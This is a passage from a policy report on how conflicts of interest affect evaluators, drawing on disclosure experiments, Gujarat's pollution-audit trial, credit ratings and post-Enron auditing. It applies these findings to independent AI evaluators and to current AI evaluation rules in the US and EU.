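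| NeurIPS | Authors | Readers of the final paper | No | No |
| FTC guides | Advertisers and endorsers | Consumers | Usually not, if the firm's name is clear | Probably, if the paper promotes a product |

The FTC does not always accept disclosure as an excuse. It regards a review site that sells higher places in its rankings as deceptive even if the site admits taking money, because the payments determine the rankings. A company is also liable if it advertises an expert's claim that a product is "clinically proven" while hiding a larger, better study that found no benefit.

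### Advice that got worse after a warning

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether a warning protects the person who receives it. The details below come from Cain's dissertation of the same name. The researchers assigned 147 students to be estimators, who guessed the value of jars of coins, or advisers, who suggested values to the estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

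Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict of interest, not disclosed | Conflict of interest, disclosed |
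|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| How far the suggestion exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators became warier, and their guesses averaged $6.02 below the suggestions with disclosure, compared with $3.35 below without it. But this extra $2.67 discount didn't make up for the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew. They also earned less, $1.25 a round with disclosure compared with $1.59 without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

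Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The same authors examined both mechanisms in a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Students in the coin experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off. Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. It involved 261 people and the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 when their incentive was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. The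 estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected earnings in a similar way.

Unlike these advisers, an AI evaluator publishes under its own name and may lose its reputation if others can't reproduce its results. A vendor whose private tests nobody can repeat is more like the advisers. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that experiments in which disclosure helps are often also unrealistic, because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most evaluators with conflicts of interest probably believe what they write.

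### Doctors and peer reviewers

Medical readers respond inconsistently to disclosure. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American internists summaries of invented trials of three drugs, varying how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell rigorous trials from weak ones. But they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the National Institutes of Health had (odds ratio 0.52), and they marked down rigorous company-funded trials as well as weak ones.

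Disclosure had no clear effect on Dutch psychiatrists, however. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 of them to judge a summary of an invented trial. The average credibility score was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial of general practitioners, also found no evidence that statements about funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on the doctors' confidence.

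Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers presented the summaries. The psychiatrists saw only one, while the American doctors saw several in a row with different funders, which draws attention to the funding. John and colleagues raise this as a general weakness of such experiments. They add that doctors who know they are in a study may express distrust of industry because they think that answer is expected.

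John and colleagues avoided both problems by running their experiment on real submissions to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, the journal sent 1,480 manuscripts to reviewers. For each manuscript, software randomly chose whether the first reviewer would receive the authors' ICMJE disclosures, then alternated for the others. The main analysis compared reviews of the same manuscript by reviewers who did and did not receive the disclosures.

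Reviewers who received the disclosures gave an average rating of 2.74 on a five-point scale, and those who did not gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is −0.05 to 0.26, so disclosure could have lowered these ratings by at most 0.05 points. Reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them, but when asked what ratings they would have given with the opposite information, they gave almost the same ones.

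### Who can use a disclosure?

These results may differ because the readers differed in what they could do with the information. The students had only a brief look at the jar to compare with the advice, so they had to guess how much to subtract. The American doctors had only a summary, so the simplest response was to distrust the whole trial. The peer reviewers had the full manuscript but no instructions on how a conflict should affect their score. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests this is probably why they ignored it.

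The reviewers may also have thought they could judge the methods directly without knowing who had paid. But standard quality checks did not explain the sponsorship effect in drug trials, so a reviewer who finds no flaw still has some reason to be cautious.

The right amount of caution is hard to work out. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI models, a single honest evaluator gave favourable reports to 400 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. Now suppose that sponsorship makes favourable reports 1.27 times as common, the ratio Cochrane found for drug trials. This adds 135 favourable reports. If every unfavourable report is equally likely to change, 27 of the extra reports go to safe models and 108 to unsafe ones. The chance that a model with a favourable report is safe becomes

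(400 + 27) / (500 + 135) ≈ 67%.

A reader who ignores the sponsor will put the chance at 80%, and one who disregards the report will stay at 50%, both far from the correct figure of 67%. To reach 67%, a reader needs to know how large the sponsorship effect is, and nobody has measured that for AI evaluations.

If an investigator's finances raise serious doubts about a study, the FDA can audit the data, ask the company for new analyses or another independent study, or refuse to rely on the results. It can also consider whether blinding or objective measurements already protect the study from bias. A large customer or a government buyer could similarly ask for the test records from an AI evaluation or pay for a repeat, but most people who read about the evaluation in a blog post can't.

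Disclosures also help researchers who study many reports together. If AI evaluators named their funders as often as drug trial researchers do, researchers could eventually estimate how strongly the results of AI evaluations are related to who funded them.

Having to disclose payments might also discourage people from accepting them, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises several studies of laws on payments to doctors. After a Massachusetts law, prescriptions fell for both branded and generic versions of some drugs. The federal law hardly changed companies' average payments but concentrated the money on fewer doctors. Another study found that state laws requiring public disclosure reduced payments to doctors who had accepted less than $100 and increased them for those who had accepted more.

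### Ties that nobody discloses

All this assumes that people disclose their ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who, within the period each journal's rules cover, had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their staff.

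They found industry ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of all papers, so roughly six in ten papers with ties did not reveal them. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with recent industry ties, and no published paper disclosed the editor's ties.

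These figures use a broad definition. A paper counted if even one author had recently written a paper with a Google employee, and collaboration was the most common kind of tie. Only 21% of individual authors had any tie. But the public records miss a lot. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Outsiders can't recheck the count because the team withheld its dataset to avoid identifying individuals.

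Authors disclosed more often in one small medical sample. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined 21 articles on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease and found 116 authors with relevant payments, of whom 89 disclosed all their payments, 12 disclosed some and 15 disclosed none. The two rates are not directly comparable, because this study counted authors and payments, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted papers and included collaborations. But medical authors know that others can look up many of their payments, and social media researchers face no such check.

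The closest figures for AI research come from Abdalla and Abdalla, who counted computer science professors' ties to technology companies but not how often the professors' papers failed to disclose them. The nondisclosure rate in social media research may be a poor guide to AI research, since many AI papers are openly written by company staff. But it shows that a declaration of "no competing interests" can be very weak evidence that there are none, even in the most prestigious journals.

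### A model disclosure for AI evaluations

A useful disclosure would tell readers which way an interest might bias the findings and what the sponsor could influence. The FTC requires only enough detail for consumers to judge how much a connection matters. Readers of an AI evaluation need more detail, for the reasons in the table.

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Everyone who funded the test, including through an intermediary | Readers can see which result each funder would prefer |
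| Amount or share of income | The fee, or the sponsor's share of the evaluator's yearly income, and any shareholdings | Readers can see how much the evaluator depends on the sponsor |
| Access | Free computing power, unreleased models or internal records, and whether the sponsor can withdraw them | An evaluator that takes no fee may still fear losing access |
| Role in design | Who proposed the question and chose the tasks, comparators, settings and stopping point | These choices can change a result without any false data |
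| Right to review | Who saw the draft, what they could block, how long they had and what they removed | Readers can tell the removal of secrets from a publication veto |
| Earlier unpublished tests | How many other tests of this model or its variants the sponsor commissioned, and why the results are not public | A favourable report means much less if it is one of several |
| Products sold | Anything the evaluator or sponsor sells that the finding would promote | Vendor research can involve a conflict of interest even when no outside sponsor pays |

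Checkmarx's statement about its study of AI-written code covered only part of the fourth item. METR's notice about its agreement with OpenAI covered much of the third and fifth. The question about shareholdings should also cover major donors. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 allows evaluators to leave these donors' stakes undisclosed.

Usually only the sponsor can answer the question about earlier tests, because evaluators may not know about each other. The sponsor should therefore sign that part of the disclosure. If it refuses, the evaluator can at least report the refusal.

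Here is how a completed disclosure might look for an invented evaluator, Northgate, and an invented developer, Orrin:

> Orrin paid Northgate $120,000 for this test, about 15% of Northgate's income last year. Northgate owns no Orrin shares. It sells software for monitoring AI agents. Orrin also provided free access to an unreleased model and could have withdrawn that access at any time. Orrin proposed the question and limited each task to 5 million tokens. Northgate chose the tasks and the scoring method. Orrin had ten days to remove trade secrets from the draft and removed one paragraph, which did not affect the conclusions. Orrin says that two other firms tested this model and that Orrin has not published their reports.

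With this information, a customer could ask Orrin for the two missing reports, and another laboratory could repeat the test with a higher token limit. By contrast, a notice from the brokerage Charles Schwab, which Cain quotes, warns that the company, its staff or its consultants "may have" positions in the securities it discusses. That wording covers almost every possibility, so an investor learns nothing from it about the particular recommendation.

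The disclosure should also appear next to the main result, including in the press release. The FTC doesn't consider a disclosure clear if consumers see an endorsement immediately but have to click "more" to find out who paid for it. Evaluators should agree on the wording before they sign a contract, because the contract may later restrict what they can disclose, as Epoch AI's did for FrontierMath.

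## Which payment arrangements make evaluators more accurate?

Disclosure tells readers about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the sponsor still chooses and pays the evaluator. Researchers have rarely been able to test what happens when someone else chooses and pays the evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested this with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

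### How Gujarat's plants hired their auditors

In 1996 a court ordered the most polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its audit firm. The auditors had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but an honest audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. This happened despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the board could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

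Independent teams later repeated some of the measurements at plants that still hired their own auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the repeat readings. If plants had been controlling their emissions to stay just within the limit, the repeat readings would have shown the same cluster.

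### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants that the audit rule covered in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of them to move to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

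In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They then averaged the results for water and for air, and combined them:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2.

An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings would score zero. Because the score is an average, differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out, so it detects consistent bias better than carelessness. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

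At the end of the second year, the researchers repeated readings at plants in both groups. The table gives approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, across all the pollutants they compared.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

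The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparisons within the same firm gave much the same result, so the improvement did not come from attracting firms that were more honest. A firm that passed a dirty plant when paid by the plant would often fail a similar one when paid from the pool.

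About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper found a clear fall only in water pollution.

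Honest audits hardly changed the share of readings within the limit, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

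### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment doesn't show which part of the new system made auditors more accurate. Every plant in that system got random auditor assignment, payment from a central pool, the higher fee and repeat visits together, so the 80% figure is the effect of all four changes combined. Testing only assignment, payment and rechecking in every combination would have split the 473 plants into eight groups of about 59, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately.

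There is some weaker evidence on two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, exactly when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, if nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants that still paid them directly, perhaps because they now thought a recheck could happen anywhere.

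Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. Rechecks alone do little if plants can still hire auditors known for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the work costs will still skip the measurements. This is economic reasoning that they did not test, but the old system does support one part of it, since its reports were worthless despite certification and compulsory rotation of audit firms.

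Gujarat has since adopted about half of the package. From 2015, the board's software assigned auditors at random and plants paid a fixed fee. Officials had still not introduced on-site rechecks four years later, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suspects that the cause was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The experiment did not test this partial reform, though it may well be an improvement.

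India's national rules now take a similar approach. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, assign auditors at random and bar them from having a financial interest in the projects they audit. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also still mention audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems inconsistent with random assignment.

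### When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers

Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid, whereas in bond ratings mainly the payer changed. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating agency grades how likely the borrower (the issuer) is to repay it. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then switched to charging issuers too.

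Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of the same bond as a yardstick. If the economy improved, both agencies' ratings should rise together, so the effect of the switch is the change in the gap between them:

(S&P after − Moody's after) − (S&P before − Moody's before).

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, then rose until the two no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. The rise was worth roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974 dollars, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million.

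The comparison assumes that nothing else would have brought the two agencies' ratings together in 1974. This is more plausible because S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for those whose issuers had more reason to want a better grade. A general change of method should have affected other bonds' ratings too.

But a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid. To find out, researchers have to check which borrowers defaulted. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) did this for a related question and found that firms with a longer relationship with their rating agency had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those firms' bonds.

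Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of ratings of complex debt products within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

Agencies paid by the investors who rely on their ratings can also have conflicts of interest. Low-rated bonds pay more interest, but regulators often make institutions hold more capital against them, so some investors would like a risky bond to have a high rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards what their investor clients wanted, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated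 investors.

A customer who pays for a test of an AI model could have the same problem. A company that has already built its product on a cheap model would rather not learn that the model is unsafe.

### Auditing after Enron

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which let companies keep paying their own auditors but limited the relationship between the two.

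An accounting firm can no longer sell an audit client certain other services, including valuations, actuarial work and the running of its internal audit, according to FindLaw. The same rules bar the two most senior partners on an audit from serving a client for more than five years in a row. A firm also cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm within the past year.

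The Act also created an outside inspector of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. According to Duflo and colleagues, the Board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator wanted Congress to go further by making companies change audit firms regularly. The Act instead asked for a study of the idea, according to the textbook site Pressbooks.

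It is hard to tell how much these rules improved audits. Congress changed the rules on side work, partners, hiring and inspection at about the same time, and for public companies generally, so simply comparing audits before and after can't separate the effects of the rules from each other or from the effect of the scandal. Brundage cites evidence that audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the report personally, and he thinks that cooling-off periods and limits on side work reduce bias. But he also writes that auditing had become "rubber stamping" before the 2008 financial crisis, when the Act was already several years old.

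Partner rotation and bans on consulting will probably bring only a partial improvement. In laboratory experiments on auditor bias, people favoured the client even when their fee was fixed, so a ban on consulting would leave some of the bias in place. Partner rotation changes the person but not the firm, so the new partner has as much reason as the old one to keep the client's fee. Gujarat's rule went further by forcing plants to change firms, but it failed when plants could choose the next firm.

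### Selection, payment, checking and the cost of error

These cases differ in who selects the evaluator, who pays, who checks the work, and what a wrong answer costs the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks | What the evaluator risks by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | Its certificate, in theory |
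| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings | Part of its fee in the second year, and perhaps its certificate |
| Gujarat, reform of 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price | Officials, on paper only as of 2019 | No accuracy pay |
| S&P after 1974 | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, once borrowers default | Its reputation |
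| US company audits after 2002 | The company's audit committee | The company | An outside inspectorate | Fines, or the right to audit public companies |

People who complain about sponsored research usually mean the payer, but selection may matter more. Suppose that a developer's next contract is worth $400,000 in profit to an evaluator, and that a lenient report raises the evaluator's chance of winning it from 50% to 80%. Leniency is then worth 0.3 × $400,000 = $120,000. If someone rechecks one report in five, as in Gujarat, and a recheck exposes leniency half the time, the evaluator has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed

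$120,000 / 0.10 = $1.2 million

to make honesty the better bet. Rechecking every report would bring this down to $240,000. If a third party awards the next contract at random, leniency gains the evaluator nothing, and almost any penalty is enough. The developer could then pay the bill itself without doing much harm, provided it can't set the amount or hold the money back.

Fines can discourage deliberate leniency but do little about unintentional bias. Repeat measurements can show evaluators how large their errors are, even when those errors are unintentional. Auditors in Gujarat got this feedback when researchers applied the bonus formula to the auditors' first-year readings to show them how it worked.

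An accuracy bonus rewards an evaluator for agreeing with a second measurement, whether or not the result favors the client, so it differs from the success fees that most codes forbid. The New York attorney general used a simpler remedy in 2008, when the credit rating agencies agreed to charge for their ratings up front. That stops a client from withholding payment after a bad grade, but the client can still hire a different agency next time.

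Reputation can also make evaluators somewhat more accurate, at no cost to the public. Duflo and colleagues found signs that even in Gujarat a few auditors were paid more because people trusted them. They think large, well-known firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that the US record shows this isn't enough without a regulator.

### What these arrangements cost

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they call the figures far from definitive. Research funds paid for the central pool, so the experiment doesn't show who would pay for one permanently or whether plants would accept a levy.

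Random assignment can also send an evaluator who lacks the right expertise. This hardly mattered in Gujarat, because dozens of certified firms could take the same standard samples. But an auditor of complicated accounts may need a year to learn how a company works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such fields. In Mählmann's study, however, long relationships seem to have given borrowers time to learn how to influence their ratings.

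A company may also be less open with an evaluator it did not choose. The plants in Gujarat's new system showed no clear sign of resisting. In the first year, 70% of them submitted an audit, compared with 74% of the other plants, and in the second year 70% did, compared with 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, plants risked closure by law if they submitted no audit, and about three in ten still submitted none.

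### How AI models differ from factories

There are far fewer AI evaluators than the work requires. Brundage estimates that a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. These organisations also specialise, with one testing for deception and another for biological risks. If only two organisations can run a particular test, choosing between them at random still gives the developer its preferred evaluator half the time.

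The shortage of clients also makes it hard to apply independence rules from other fields, where an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five frontier developers would get 20% from each. Brundage suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work. Long cooling-off periods would rule out many of the former developer staff the field relies on, so he would let these people do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it.

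Rechecking is harder as well. Two teams that sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, and the law says what reading is too high. Scores on AI benchmarks vary by chance from run to run. Suppose that an evaluator's scores are 3 points too high on average, and that both its scores and the repeat ones have a standard deviation of 2 points. The number of rechecked tests needed for an 80% chance of detecting the bias is

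(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2² + 2²) / 3² ≈ 7.

A single recheck would be weak evidence of bias, but a regulator that kept a record of each evaluator's work could detect bias fairly soon. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that was evaluated, because companies often update their models within weeks.

The most important findings may not include a measurement that another team can reproduce. Two honest teams can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and Brundage points out that the field has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to settle the disagreement. An accuracy bonus would be dangerous here. If it rewarded agreement with a second opinion, evaluators would learn to guess the other team's answer, and a team that noticed something new would lose money. Bonuses suit benchmark scores and counts of successful attacks, where somebody can run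 the test again. For judgements of risk, a fixed fee and a published record of past predictions would be safer.

Brundage wants the field to find alternatives to payment by the developer before it grows much larger, and lists insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators among the candidates. Insurers would lose money if an evaluator missed a danger, but they might not object if the evaluator exaggerated one, because that would justify a higher premium.

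Any of these arrangements could replace the developer's fee, but evaluators would still need the developer to give them access. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it had to let OpenAI approve its report. An assigned evaluator with a guaranteed fee would also depend on the developer for access unless the developer had a duty to provide it, as the plants in Gujarat did.

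## What do current rules and proposals require of AI evaluators?

A court ordered Gujarat's plants to submit audits, but AI developers face few comparable duties. The most detailed rules for AI evaluators come from the evaluators themselves. Most laws passed so far require developers to describe their testing but not to accept tests by outsiders.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum.

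AEF-1 sets conditions for individual evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

On independence, AEF-1 requires that the developer not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. This seems to allow paid evaluators, since an ordinary fee is not obviously control. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard also bars people from evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family own shares in it. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the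 developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman objects that this last question ignores recent jobs and job offers. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussion is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the "No" that the question required.

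AEF-1 forbids only the developer under test from controlling the evaluator. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess it from the inside. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds those shares, it owns part of a company that is examining its main rival, though the investment does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman cites a stricter rule from medicine, where two American heart associations let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

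The eight founding members include Transluce, METR, the research organisation RAND and a group at Princeton University. METR's reports include the completed checklist. Dave and colleagues report that the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, has endorsed key provisions. But evaluators answer the checklist's questions themselves, and no outside body appears to check their answers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

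The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more from evaluators who work inside a developer. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would bar any frontier AI company, not just the one under test, from owning or governing these evaluators. They also could not accept payment that depends on their findings or do other significant business with frontier AI companies. Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture to build a practice for this kind of evaluation. Whether Accenture meets the condition on other business depends on how much other work it does with frontier AI companies.

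### What Europe requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic risk". One clause, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

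The Code requires signatories to have their models tested by outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for instance through an open call, and found nobody qualified. It must then justify this to the AI Office. A developer that does use an outside evaluator picks the evaluator itself and must explain its choice.

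What makes an AI evaluator qualified and independent is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on the question.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint experts to do this work, and they must be independent of AI developers. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

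Of the rules in force, this is the closest to Gujarat's experiment, because the developer does not choose the evaluator and cannot lawfully refuse it. But the Commission decides when to use the power, so a developer may never be evaluated this way.

Rules elsewhere mostly let developers assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment, while only 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. The strongest independent checks came from financial supervision and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the institutions it licenses that qualified outsiders must review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

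### American laws on testing and on reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but they can comply by truthfully reporting that none were.

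After Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the legislature amended it to follow California's law closely. Like that law, it requires large developers to report on their safety work but not to hire an evaluator.

Several newer laws and bills concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The details of the 2026 measures and Ohio's bill come from Kalkar and colleagues.

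| Measure | Status | Must a developer accept an outside test or audit? | Who approves evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, but it must report outsiders' involvement | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | No, but it must report on its safety work | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, an audit every year from 2028 | No named body |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
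| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | The state's attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Mainly CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

Of the state laws in the table, only Illinois' requires an outside audit. A large developer must "retain a third party", so it chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. That probably rules out owning shares in them, but it is hard to see how it could rule out accepting the audit fee. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and need not involve any new tests of a model.

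The long intervals between assessments are another weakness. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months. At that rate, a developer would release about six models between annual audits and about three between the six-monthly assessments in the federal bills. An evaluation of a particular model would stop being useful before the next assessment, although an audit of the company's procedures could remain useful until then.

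California's SB 813 regulates the evaluators. Organisations that want the title of independent verification organisation (IVO) must show the state their expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

Some of the evidence of public support for these laws comes from an organisation with a conflict of interest. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, reported that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% wanted compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. This is consistent with Fathom's result, but the poll did not ask about IVOs by name, and people who support safety standards may not support Fathom's preferred way of enforcing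 them.

### Three designs for independent checks

The main proposals from researchers would go further than these laws, but each concentrates on a different part of the problem.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is mostly about how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. Brundage proposes four levels of assurance. Current audits reach only the lowest, at which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and examines the company as a whole. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and accepts that the top two are not yet feasible.

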